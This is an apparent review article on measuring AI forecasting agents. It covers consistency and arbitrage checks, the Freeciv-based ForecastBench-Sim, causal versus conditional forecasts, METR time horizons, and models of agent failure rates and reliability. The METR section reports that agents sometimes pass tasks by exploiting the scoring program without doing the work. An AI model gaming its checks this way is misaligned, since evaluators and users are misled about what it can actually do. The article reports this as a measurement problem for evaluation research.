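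Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, turned this idea into an arbitrage score, which is the largest total profit that the trader can guarantee. With fixed prices, the trader could repeat the bets for unlimited profit, so the score assumes a market in which trading moves the price. A trader who moves a price from p to p′ earns ln(p′ ÷ p) if the event happens and ln((1 − p′) ÷ (1 − p)) if it does not.

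If one of the two candidates must win, the trader does best by moving both prices to 50%. This loses 0.182 on the winner and gains 0.223 on the loser, a guaranteed profit of 0.041. In general, if the agent gives p to an event and q to its opposite,

Guaranteed profit = −2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q))

Forecasts of 50% and 60% give a profit of about 0.01, the level at which Paleka and colleagues count a check as failed. Forecasts of 89% and 1% also miss a total of 100% by ten points, but give a profit of 0.057 because the measure penalizes contradictions near certainty more heavily. A second, "frequentist" measure expresses each contradiction in standard deviations, as if the forecaster had estimated its probabilities from a limited number of random samples.

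### Ten checks and their link to accuracy

The researchers started with 242 questions from Metaculus and Manifold and 1,000 that a language model had written from news articles. All resolved in or shortly before the summer of 2024, after the tested models' training cutoffs. GPT-4o then wrote logically related questions, such as the opposite of a question or whether two events would both happen. The researchers used another prompt to rate how sensible each combination was, to avoid questions like whether SpaceX will reach a certain value if Sri Lanka's rice production rises, and a final prompt to reject sets that lacked the intended logical relation.

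Eight models from 2024, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 405B and o1-preview, answered every question separately and without search. Some ran both with and without an instruction to reason first, which made about a dozen forecasters. The table gives the correlation between arbitrage score and Brier score across these forecasters. A positive figure means that forecasters with more contradictions tended to be less accurate.

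| Check | Requirement | Platform questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B if A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Two-step conditional | The same rule for three events | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| And | P(A and B) is no higher than P(A) or P(B), and at least P(A) + P(B) − 1 | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | Equal forecasts for equivalent questions | 0.57 | 0.13 |
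| Consequence | If A implies B, P(A) is no higher than P(B) | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| And–or | P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B) | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| But | P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B and not A) | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| Expected evidence | P(A) is the weighted average of P(A if B) and P(A if not B) | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| Or | P(A or B) is at least the higher of P(A) and P(B), and at most their sum | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All ten together | | 0.62 | 0.49 |

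With a dozen forecasters, chance produces a correlation stronger than 0.58 in either direction about one time in twenty. Only three of the ten news correlations are stronger than that. The two conditional checks are the most convincing because they did well on both sets of questions. The frequentist measure gave higher overall correlations, 0.85 and 0.66.

General ability explains part of the link, since better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate. The models' error rates on college-level MMLU questions correlated with their Brier scores at 0.55 and 0.38, so the overall arbitrage score predicts forecasting accuracy only slightly better than an ordinary exam does.

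Easy checks don't help rank models because most models do very well on them. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports this for two checks, one on mutually exclusive outcomes and one on outcomes that imply each other. Harder checks produced more failures. For example, OpenAI's o1-mini, then one of the best reasoning models, failed 58% of the negation checks on platform questions.

### The questions that resolve in 2028

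Paleka and colleagues also built a long-range benchmark of 3,000 consistency checks from 900 questions that resolve by the end of 2028. One set concerns whether the space industry will earn more than $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027 and how the answer depends on whether the Democrats win the House of Representatives in 2026.

Researchers can already rank models by their consistency on these questions, but the correlations in the table come from questions that resolved within months. If someone keeps the models' original forecasts, researchers can use the 2028 outcomes to check whether the more consistent models were also more accurate over about four years. That would be a useful test, though over a much shorter period than the 25 years after which Tetlock scored human forecasts.

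### Consistent and wrong

Consistency checks compare forecasts only with each other, so they cannot reveal a mistake that all the forecasts share. A forecaster who answers 50% to every question passes the negation, paraphrase and expected-evidence checks, and one who is certain of a single false account of the future passes all ten checks.

A contradiction proves that at least one forecast is wrong, but the proven error can be small. In the two-candidate election, forecasts of 60% and 60% have an average Brier score of 0.26 whoever wins. Changing both to 50% guarantees 0.25, an improvement of only 0.01. A forecaster who gives 90% to the loser and 10% to the winner is perfectly consistent but scores 0.81, which is much worse.

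Paleka and colleagues tested whether removing contradictions improves accuracy. Their program asked GPT-4o mini a question and its opposite, then used the trader's best prices as the new forecast. Four rounds of this correction reduced the share of failed negation checks from 43% to 9%, but the Brier score worsened from 0.185 to 0.201 and the average violation on the conditional check doubled. Using paraphrases instead of opposites improved the Brier score to 0.175. The researchers concluded that greater consistency on one check did not reliably improve accuracy or consistency on the others.

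Newer models still show a link between consistency and accuracy. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked 15 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, for the chances that a stock's next daily return would fall in various ranges, then calculated the largest profit a trader could guarantee per dollar staked. This profit ranged from 0.2 cents for GPT-OSS-120B to 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2, while Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. The models' rankings on the two measures had a correlation of 0.91.

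This strong correlation comes from one narrow task, and some of the models may have been trained on data that covers the dates being forecast. A model that had memorized the outcomes would be both accurate and consistent, which would strengthen the correlation.

A consistency score depends on the prompt as well as the model. When Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B about all 14 ranges in one prompt, its contradictions nearly disappeared, although it had learned nothing new about the stock. Irrelevant remarks, such as a note that the requester's phone battery was at 70%, increased the contradictions, and the most disruptive remarks multiplied them by about ten.

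The same researchers asked about a single day's return 2, 5 and 10 years ahead. The guaranteed profit was 0.8, 0.7 and 0.8 cents per dollar, compared with 0.2 cents for the next day. The long-range prompts were also worded differently, so distance may not explain the increase. Researchers can therefore measure consistency at ten years, but they cannot yet check whether more consistent forecasts are also more accurate at that range.

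### Training a model to be consistent

A measure that tracks accuracy may stop doing so once developers train models to score well on it. A model could learn to make its forecasts consistent, for example by answering 50% to every question, without learning more about the world.

Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence on this so far in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*. They gave ForecastBench questions from May to July 2026 to a GPT-5.1 agent that could search the web. For each question, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote roughly six related ones. A smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B, then read the agent's forecasts and reasoning for the whole group and revised the forecasts. Its training rewarded accuracy, consistency and staying close to the original forecasts.

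The table compares this method with alternatives. A negative change is an improvement. "Totals" are cases where the probabilities of exclusive outcomes should add up to 100%. "Ordering" covers cases where one outcome cannot be more likely than another, such as a win by at least 5% compared with a win by at least 1%.

| Method | Change in Brier score | Errors in totals | Errors in ordering |
|---|---|---|---|
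| Full method | −9.3% | −86% | −83% |
| No reward for consistency | −9.7% | −52% | −37% |
| Ten runs of one question instead of related questions | −8.9% | −58% | −50% |
| No access to the agent's reasoning | −2.7% | −82% | −79% |
| Plain average of ten runs | −6.6% | −42% | −53% |
| Smallest change that removes all contradictions | −2.8% | −100% | −100% |
| GPT-5.1 told to make the forecasts consistent | +4.0% | −100% | −100% |

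The reward for consistency made the forecasts more consistent, but accuracy was about the same without it (p = 0.70). The related questions also added little accuracy, since ten runs of a single question worked almost as well. The gain seems to have come mainly from training on outcomes and from reading the agent's reasoning.

In the last row, GPT-5.1 removed every contradiction but was less accurate than the agent it was correcting. Ranking these methods by consistency alone would put the least accurate one first.

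Consistency is more informative when developers don't train for it. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) describes an 8-billion-parameter model whose training rewarded only correct and well-calibrated answers, but its arbitrage score on the 2028 questions improved by 44% and its frequentist score by 19%. This improvement was a side effect of learning to forecast, so it is better evidence of long-range ability than the same improvement in a model rewarded for consistency. The evidence is still indirect, because none of those questions has resolved yet.

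Some researchers want to train for consistency anyway, because contradictory forecasts are hard to use in decisions. Andrews's *Revealed Rationality* (2026) proposes a training penalty that grows with the size of the contradiction. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) proposes an adversary that searches for new contradictions, so that a model cannot pass by learning a fixed list of checks. The adversary would make the checks harder to game, but it could not find an error that all the forecasts share.

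### Forecasting a game of Freeciv

A simulated world supplies the outcomes that consistency checks lack. In June 2026, Lee and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute released ForecastBench-Sim, in which models forecast games of Freeciv, a strategy game modelled on the Civilization series. Software plays all the civilizations, which build cities, develop technologies, collect gold and fight wars.

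The forecaster receives a report on the game at turn 60, with about 300 lines of tables and events and a map for every tenth turn. In one game, a civilization called Komi has 19 cities and 261 gold, while two of its four rivals have lost all their territory. The benchmark includes 4,655 yes-or-no questions, such as whether Komi will have more than 25 cities at turn 240, and 2,310 questions with numerical answers, such as how many cities it will have. The outcomes come from seven later turns, from 90 to 270.

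For a numerical question, the model gives five values, including one that it predicts the outcome has a 10% chance of falling below. The score is, in effect, a Brier score summed over every possible threshold, so it rewards a range that is narrow and in the right place.

The main comparison covered nine models from 2025. On yes-or-no questions, GPT-5.1 did best with a Brier score of 0.220, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did worst with 0.313. The average score rose from 0.205 at turn 90 to a peak of 0.287 at turn 210, then fell to 0.264 at turn 270, the longest range. Always answering 50% would have scored 0.25, which is better than the models' average at turn 270. On numerical questions, the average error was almost five times as large at turn 270 as at turn 90.

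The models could read the report, since they made almost no mistakes on questions about turn 60 itself, but they had trouble predicting what came later, especially disasters. In a related analysis, about half of the civilizations' treasuries at the longest lead times fell below a level that only 10% should have fallen below.

These results are less precise than the thousands of questions suggest, because all of them come from 11 games, and one early war could decide hundreds of answers. There is also no useful human baseline yet. In a pilot, ten people answered 24 numerical questions, and their average forecast scored 0.154, slightly worse than the 0.152 from spreading the probability evenly (lower is better).

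### Replaying one position many times

A single outcome may be a fluke, so Lee and colleagues propose replaying a saved game many times with different random numbers and scoring the forecast against the share of runs in which the event happens.

Suppose Komi exceeds 25 cities in 120 of 200 replays, or 60%, and one agent forecast 55% while another forecast 70%. If Komi succeeds in the only recorded game, the agents' squared errors are 0.20 and 0.09, so the worse forecast looks better. Measured against the 60% frequency, the errors are 0.0025 and 0.01, and the 55% forecast correctly ranks first. With 200 replays, luck typically moves the frequency by only about 3.5 percentage points.

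Replays would remove most of the luck from an agent's score for one position, but the benchmark would still need many different games to show whether the agent does well from other positions.

### Plain, conditional and causal forecasts

A plain forecast gives the chance of B. A conditional forecast gives the chance of B if A happens, and a causal forecast gives the chance of B if someone brings A about. People choosing a policy usually need the causal forecast, but ordinary questions can test only plain and conditional forecasts.

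The difference matters when A and B share a cause. Imagine 200 replays of a Freeciv game, in which a neighbour soon attacks Komi in half of the runs. Komi usually becomes a republic in peacetime and rarely does so in war. Peace also helps it save more than 1,000 gold, while in this invented example the form of government has no effect on gold or on the chance of war:

| | Becomes a republic | Does not |
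|---|---|---|
| Peace | 80 runs, 56 rich | 20 runs, 14 rich |
| War | 20 runs, 4 rich | 80 runs, 16 rich |

Komi gets rich in 90 of the 200 runs, so the right plain forecast is 45%. It gets rich in 60 of the 100 runs in which it becomes a republic, so the right forecast conditional on a republic is 60%. In the runs without a republic, it gets rich 30% of the time. If the experimenter makes Komi a republic at the start of every run, it still gets rich in 45% of them, so the right causal forecast is 45%. An adviser who looked only at the conditional forecasts would mistakenly recommend a republic.

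Real politics has the same problem. In an example from Astral Codex Ten, a bad economy helps the opposition win an election and then continues, so the opposition's victory would predict economic trouble without causing it.

Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute told Astral Codex Ten that an AI could approach a causal forecast by combining many conditional ones. In the Freeciv example, the figure is 70% in peaceful runs and 20% in wartime runs, with or without a republic, so the republic's apparent benefit disappears when peaceful and wartime runs are compared separately. Ten yes-or-no background factors would produce 1,024 combinations, too many for a person but manageable for software. The method works only if the forecaster includes the factors that matter. At least one company already tries something like this, but nobody has published a study of how well it works.

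### How well AI handles conditions

The AI systems that struggled with the institute's conditional questions around late 2025 apparently did not fully understand what a condition meant. In November 2026, the institute's researchers would not guess whether current systems were better or worse than an average intelligent person. They expected results from a new benchmark within a few months.

Freeciv lets researchers test causal forecasts directly, because they can copy a saved game, change one thing and play on. Lee and colleagues ran two pilots, making a civilization a republic in one and giving it 500 gold in the other. They compared each model's original forecast with its forecast after learning of the change, and scored both against the altered game. Knowing about the change improved all nine models' average scores, by 0.029 to 0.057 for the republic and 0.013 to 0.062 for the gold, so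 the models took some account of the changes.

A separate test with Claude Opus 4.5 was less encouraging. The model's Brier score was 0.169 without a condition and 0.165 with a meaningless one, but 0.360 when the condition was the switch to a republic, which is much worse than always answering 50%. Lee and colleagues take this as a sign that the model reacted to the content of the condition and not just to the word "if". It isn't possible to tell from the score alone whether the model misjudged the effect of a republic or the altered games were harder to predict.

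Neither pilot measures how accurately a model predicts the size of an effect. Researchers would have to replay both the original and the altered game many times to measure that, because one run of each can differ by luck.

### From a game to politics and economics

The institute's researchers concede that the real world is harder to forecast than Freeciv. According to Astral Codex Ten, they argue that the game can still help because the gap in skill between plain, conditional and causal forecasts may be similar in both. If a model forecasts games well but loses most of its skill when a question includes an intervention, it may have the same weakness on real-world questions about taxes or policing.

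The main objection is that the game removes much of what makes causal questions hard in politics. Freeciv has fixed rules, and its software players do not reason about a policy the way voters, companies or foreign governments do. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that skill against these players may not transfer to worlds with adaptive opponents. Economists have no rulebook and must work out which facts matter, whereas the report lists the main facts in a few hundred lines and a model may already know from the published rules what a republic does.

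The available data weakly support the idea that forecasting skill in simulated worlds transfers to real questions. Across 30 models, yes-or-no scores in Freeciv had a rank correlation of 0.43 with scores on ForecastBench's dataset questions. The correlation was 0.63 for turn 90 but only 0.17 for turn 210. The Freeciv scores correlated about as well (0.48) with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of general ability, so the game may partly measure how capable a model is overall. These comparisons involve only plain forecasts, and nobody has shown that models that do well on interventions in the game do well on real ones.

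For now, failure in Freeciv is more informative than success. If a model confuses a conditional forecast with a causal one even when it has the rules and the relevant facts, it will probably make the same mistake in economic policy, where it has neither. But a model that succeeds in Freeciv may still fail in economic policy because it overlooks a common cause that no report mentions.

Lee and colleagues suggest adding other simulators, including models of epidemics, which would bring the questions closer to real policy. But an epidemic simulator contains its designers' assumptions about how people respond to an outbreak. If those assumptions are wrong, an agent could score very well by predicting the simulator and still give a health ministry bad advice.

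## Reliability as tasks grow longer

Forecasting a distant event and working through a long task are different skills, but an agent that follows hundreds of questions for months needs both. One wrong note or a broken search tool can spoil forecasts the agent would otherwise have got right. Researchers have mostly studied long tasks in software, where a program can check the result as soon as the agent finishes. Between early 2025 and early 2026, the tasks that the best agents complete half the time grew from about one hour long to more than ten. The tasks they complete 80% of the time grew much less, from about 15 minutes to about an hour.

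### Human time as a measure of difficulty

These lengths come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the measure, called a time horizon. An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of tasks it completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long they take skilled humans.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page that tracks the results, explains the procedure. METR pays software engineers, machine-learning specialists and security experts to do each task as fast as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeeded, or an expert's estimate if METR has no reliable times. METR then launches six runs of the agent on each task, scores each run as a success or a failure, and fits a curve:

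Chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

Here t is the task length, h is the 50% horizon, and β determines how fast success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon, where the curve passes through 80%, is h ÷ 4^(1/β).

AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview with a METR researcher, uses the example of Claude Opus 4.5, which has a 50% horizon of about 4 hours and 50 minutes. That figure is based on how long the tasks take people, and agents usually finish several times faster. It also doesn't mean that the agent can replace an employee for five hours, because the people METR timed had no background in the project and so were more like new freelancers than experienced staff.

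METR counts a task as long only if its parts are connected, so a thousand separate one-hour maths problems still count as one-hour tasks. By that rule, an agent that answers 330 unrelated forecasting questions has done 330 short tasks. Keeping 330 forecasts up to date for three months, as in FutureSim, is closer to one long task, because the agent's later work depends on its earlier notes.

### A test with few long tasks left

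Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which uses a larger set of tasks, the doubling time since 2023 was 131 days. By May 2026, METR could say only that the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours. Only 5 of the 228 tasks in METR's set take people that long, and METR warns that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable.

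Because so few hard tasks are left, the results depend more on how METR analyses the data. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a mistake in the curve fitting. Correcting it cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had a smaller effect on older models.

Cheating has a much larger effect. An agent can sometimes pass a task by exploiting the scoring program instead of doing the work. METR's estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11, 71 or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored the runs in which the model cheated. The highest figure is about 25 times the lowest, which equals about 20 months of progress at the rate since 2023.

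METR published a new round of tests on 20 November 2026. The full title of Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, the new tests include much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models do worse on work that requires judgment than on coding.

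Agents' performance at work may also be improving more slowly than the tests suggest. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam reports that in OpenAI's internal data from June to October 2026, the length of tasks that agents completed with 80% success grew far more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. Those extrapolations are forecasts, not METR's own measurements, and staff may give better agents harder tasks, which would hide some of the improvement. But the data are a good reason not to treat a 16-hour horizon as two days of ordinary office work.

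### A constant rate of failure

People who rely on an agent usually need it to succeed much more than half the time. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple way to estimate the horizon at any success rate. It assumes that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human work. A two-hour task is then two one-hour tasks in a row, and the agent has to get through both, so doubling the length squares the chance of success. If T is the 50% horizon,

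Chance of success = 2^(−t ÷ T)

Radioactive atoms decay in the same way, and T is the agent's half-life. Setting the chance to 80% gives

80% horizon = T × ln(0.8) ÷ ln(0.5) = 0.322 × T

By the same calculation, the 90% horizon is about 1/7 of T, the 99% horizon about 1/69, and the 99.9% horizon about 1/693. An agent with a 50% horizon of an eight-hour working day would be 99% reliable only on tasks of up to about seven minutes.

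The formula worked fairly well for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model when Ord wrote. It has done much worse for later models, shown here with the estimates METR first published for each:

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon predicted | 80% horizon from METR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 19 min | 15 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 93 min | 27 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14 h 30 min | 4 h 40 min | 63 min |

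METR's later correction doesn't explain the gap. Even if it cut Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by the full 20%, the formula would still predict an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 44 minutes.

If Opus 4.5 failed at a constant rate, it would have a 94% chance of completing a 27-minute task. METR's curve gives it 80%, so it fails about three times as often as a constant rate predicts. On tasks longer than its 50% horizon, it does better than a constant rate predicts. At 20 hours, METR's curve gives it about a 30% chance instead of 6%, although few tasks are long enough to check this.

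From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon grew about 15-fold and the 80% horizon about fourfold. METR expects horizons at high reliability to follow the same trend as the 50% horizon, because the two trends had been very similar. But these figures suggest that the 80% horizon has fallen behind, though estimates for single models are noisy.

The 80% horizon is especially uncertain. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found that tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. When length matters so little, a small change in the success rate changes the horizon a lot. On METR's curve for Opus 4.5, raising the required success rate from 80% to 83% shortens the horizon from 27 minutes to about 19.

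### A falling failure rate or a mixture of tasks

Ord changed his mind after Hamilton (2026), in *Peto's paradox and the future of AI agents*, fitted a more flexible formula to METR's data:

Chance of success = 2^(−(t ÷ T)^k)

The failure rate is constant if k is 1, appears to fall as the task goes on if k is below 1, and appears to rise if k is above 1. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord accepted Hamilton's finding that k was below 1 for every model. It was around 0.6 for most models and about 0.37 for people.

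With k at 0.6, the predicted 80% horizon for Opus 4.5 is 44 minutes, closer to METR's figure of 27 minutes but still too long. A lower k would explain the model's unusually short 80% horizon, but Ord was puzzled that its estimated k was similar to those of other agents. He suggested that the data on any one model might be too noisy.

A falling failure rate could mean that an agent that got through the first hour had become less likely to fail in the second. But the same curve can appear when the agent's failure rate is constant on each task, if tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Suppose such an agent has a half-life of 30 minutes on half of the tasks and 32 hours on the rest. Overall, its 50% horizon is about 2 hours and 13 minutes. Its 80% horizon is 22 minutes, about half the 43 minutes that a single constant rate would predict. The failure rate seems to fall because nearly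 all of the agent's successes on long tasks come from the easier half.

Ord mentioned this possibility in a 2025 footnote. Zhao (2026) proved in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that METR's curve can come entirely from such a mixture whenever β is 1 or less. This condition holds if the 80% horizon is no more than a quarter of the 50% horizon, as it is for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. A better fit to the same curve therefore can't show whether an agent becomes less likely to fail as it works.

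The choice of formula matters most at high reliability. Hamilton's formula and METR's fit the data about equally well, but Ord reports that Hamilton's gives a 99% horizon one-twentieth as long as METR's. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could change the result. If the scoring rejects correct solutions on 2% of tasks, even a perfect agent scores only 98%.

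### One success in eight tries, or eight in a row

Running an agent several times on the same task shows whether its failures are spread over all tasks or concentrated on a few. Researchers summarise repeated runs in two ways. The first, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds. The second, pass^k, is the chance that all k succeed. For an agent with an average success rate of 90%, the results over eight runs depend on where the failures fall:

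| | Every run fails independently | Failures always fall on the same tasks |
|---|---|---|
| At least one success in eight | Almost 100% | 90% |
| Eight successes in a row | 43% | 90% |

An agent that succeeds in one of several runs is useful if there is a way to tell which run succeeded. A programmer can run an agent eight times and keep the version that passes the tests. A user of a forecasting agent has no such test, but can average the forecasts from eight runs.

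Real agents fall between the two columns. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) cites an older test in which OpenAI's GPT-4o completed 61% of customer-service tasks in a single run, but only 25% in all eight runs. If every run had carried the same independent risk of failure, it would have completed only 2% of the tasks all eight times. METR gives a similar example for GPT-5, which always succeeded on about a third of tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

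This makes a 50% success rate more useful than it sounds, because someone who gives an agent the same kind of task every week can learn whether the agent can do it. But a user with a new task doesn't know which third it belongs to, and running the agent again doesn't help much if it always fails that task.

Zhao used repeated runs to test whether the failure rate falls during a task. If the rate is constant, an agent is as likely to succeed twice at a one-hour task as once at a two-hour task, because both require two hours without a failure. This holds for both easy and hard tasks, so it also holds for a mixture of them. If the rate falls during a task, the agent is less likely to fail in the second hour of a two-hour task than in the first hour of a new attempt. Succeeding twice at a one-hour task is then as likely as succeeding once at a task longer than two hours.

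For the median leading model in METR's data, succeeding twice on one-hour tasks was about as likely as succeeding once on a task of only 1.3 to 1.4 hours. None of Zhao's main tests found a falling failure rate for any model. For five leading models in METR's older data, including Opus 4.5, the results favoured a rising rate. In the newer data, the evidence for a rising rate disappears if the analysis includes only tasks that METR timed people doing.

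A constant or rising failure rate means that the gap between Opus 4.5's 50% and 80% horizons probably comes from differences between tasks. But Zhao's method assumes that repeated runs of the same task are independent. If runs launched together share a fault, such as a server failure, their outcomes will agree more often and the failure rate will wrongly appear to rise. Comparing runs from separate batches reduces this problem but doesn't remove faults that persist across batches. A two-hour task may also be more than twice as difficult as a one-hour task, which would make the failure rate appear to rise even if agents never got worse as they worked. Researchers could check this by testing agents on shorter and longer versions of the same task.

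### Ten open models on 396 tasks

Khanal and colleagues ran an experiment that varied task length and repeated every run. They wrote 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing, with lengths from under five minutes to over two hours of human time. Ten open models tried each task three times in each of two harnesses, for a total of 23,392 completed runs. The researchers proposed four measures:

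| Measure | What it records |
|---|---|
| Reliability Decay Curve | The chance that all k runs succeed, at each task length |
| Variance Amplification Factor | The variance of success on long tasks, divided by the variance on short ones |
| Graceful Degradation Score | The share of a task's parts that the agent completes, weighted by importance |
| Meltdown Onset Point | The first step at which the agent's choice of tools suddenly becomes erratic |

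The Graceful Degradation Score is the most informative, because it distinguishes an agent that almost finished from one that never got started. In one software task, for example, an agent earns 0.25 for finding the cause of a slow database query, 0.35 for fixing it, 0.20 for keeping the data intact and 0.20 for passing the tests. The average scores differed sharply between fields:

| Field | Under 5 min | 5–30 min | 30–120 min | Over 120 min |
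|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| Web research | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Document processing | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.71 |

Task length hardly affected scores on document processing, because tasks that take a person a long time may take an agent only a few steps. Khanal and colleagues give the example of document tasks that take people 45 to 60 minutes and agents four to eight tool calls. Software tasks that take people the same time take agents 15 to 25 calls. A horizon measured on software is therefore a poor guide to how long an agent can work reliably in another field. Of the three domains, web research is the closest to what a forecasting agent does, and its scores fell moderately as tasks grew longer.

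Models that do about equally well on short tasks can differ widely on long ones. These are the shares of tasks that five of the models completed in a single run:

| Model | Under 5 min | Over 120 min |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 95% | 83% |
| GLM-4.5 Air | 91% | 69% |
| Qwen3 32B | 84% | 52% |
| Qwen3 30B | 77% | 31% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 73% | 61% |

Mistral was slightly behind Qwen3 30B on the short tasks and 30 points ahead on the longest. With 99 tasks at each length, a gap that large is unlikely to be luck. Mistral's nine-point lead over Qwen3 32B is less certain.

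Another reversal is doubtful. A second table in the paper ranks GLM-4.5 Air first on short tasks, with 94.9%, and fourth on the longest, but the table used here ranks it fourth on both. Every percentage in the second table corresponds to a whole number of tasks out of 99, so that table appears to count one result per task instead of averaging three.

Some of the other conclusions are weak. The Variance Amplification Factor was above 2.3 for the four best models and below 1.3 for the other six, and Khanal and colleagues call a high value a sign of capability. But the variance of a yes-or-no result is p(1 − p), where p is the success rate, so it is highest when p is 50%. GLM succeeded in 90.7% of runs on the two shorter groups of tasks and 72.7% on the two longer ones. From those rates alone, its factor should be 2.35. The reported value is 2.37, so the measure adds almost nothing to the success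 rates.

The Meltdown Onset Point flags a meltdown when an agent's last five tool calls show a sudden switch to many different tools. By this measure, the best models had the most meltdowns, in up to 19% of runs. The researchers attribute this to more ambitious strategies. Some of these runs may have been orderly, since a good agent may need several different tools in a row. The measure also misses agents that repeat the same call over and over, because they use only one tool.

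Khanal and colleagues also conclude that success falls faster than a constant failure rate predicts. They assume that a long task is four times as long as a short one, so a model that succeeds on 75.8% of short tasks should succeed on 0.758⁴, or 33%, of long ones. Qwen3 30B succeeded on 22%. Across all ten models, however, the same rule predicts an average of about 46%, which is below the actual average of 50.5%. In human time, the long tasks were also at least six times as long as the short ones, so a constant failure rate would predict even less success.

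Three runs per task are too few to measure high reliability. An agent with an 80% chance of success on a task succeeds three times in a row 51% of the time, so three successes on one task are weak evidence of high reliability. Averaging over 99 tasks gives a reasonable estimate of how often an agent succeeds three times in a row, but estimating how often it would succeed eight times in a row requires an assumption about how failures are spread. The paper's decay curves also show success in a single run, although the definition requires success in all k runs.

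Khanal and colleagues found that a scratchpad for notes did not improve any model's score on the longer tasks and lowered some scores. But in FutureSim, all three models in the memory test did better with notes. The difference may be due to how much earlier work the agents had to keep track of. Khanal and colleagues stopped each run after 70 steps, so an agent could usually still see its earlier work without notes, and writing them used up some of its steps.

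### Consistency, robustness, predictability and safety

Repeated success covers only part of what people mean by reliability. Rabanser and colleagues divide reliability into four dimensions, taken from the engineering of systems in which failures are dangerous, and propose twelve metrics for them:

| Dimension | Question about the agent | Example for a forecasting agent |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does it get the same result when run again? | Two runs give 40% and 42%, not 20% and 70% |
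| Robustness | Does it cope with small changes? | Rewording the question leaves the forecast unchanged |
| Predictability | Does its confidence show when it will fail? | Forecasts labelled as uncertain have larger errors |
| Safety | How much harm do its failures cause? | A failed search leads to a missing forecast, not to a confident wrong one |

An agent can do well on one dimension and badly on another. An agent that fails the same task every time is consistent, and its failures are easy to plan for if its confidence is low on that task. An agent that succeeds on 95% of tasks may still be unsuitable for unsupervised work if its failures include deleting a customer's records.

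Rabanser and colleagues tested several generations of models on two sets of agent tasks and found that reliability improved only slightly while accuracy rose much more. The slow growth of the 80% horizon in the three Claude models fits this result, although it is a different measure and was taken on different tasks.

The metrics are still developing. Readers found a mistake in how an early version of the preprint calculated outcome consistency, and the researchers corrected it. They describe their approach as a working way to measure reliability, not a formal definition. Combining the twelve metrics into one score would require deciding how much each matters, which depends on the use. For example, a hedge fund that averages twenty forecasts can tolerate inconsistent runs more easily than a ministry that requests only one forecast.

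### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Small differences in accuracy on each step make a large difference to how long a task an agent can finish. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and can't repair mistakes, it has an even chance of finishing a 69-step task. At 99.9%, it has an even chance of finishing one with 693 steps. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) argues that tests on short tasks can therefore make progress seem to be slowing, even when a small gain per step has greatly lengthened the tasks a model can complete.

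The researchers wanted to know why models fail when a simple task gets longer. To separate carrying out a plan from making one, they gave the models the plan and the knowledge that the task required. The models still failed as the task went on, only partly because they had more text to keep track of. They were also more likely to make a mistake if the record of their earlier turns already contained mistakes, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning.

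Suppose an agent starts with a 1% chance of making a mistake at each step, and each mistake raises that chance by 0.1 percentage points for every later step. On average, it would make about 17 mistakes in 1,000 steps, compared with 10 if the chance stayed at 1%. Over 3,000 steps, it would make about 190 instead of 30, so most of its mistakes would be due to the increased error rate.

A higher error rate after a first mistake matters most when that mistake doesn't end the task. If the first error makes an agent fail, later errors can't change the result. An agent that maintains forecasts on hundreds of questions continues after a mistake, and a wrong note about one election may lead to poor forecasts on several related questions. FutureSim's agents made a similar mistake when they treated guesses in their own notes as established facts.

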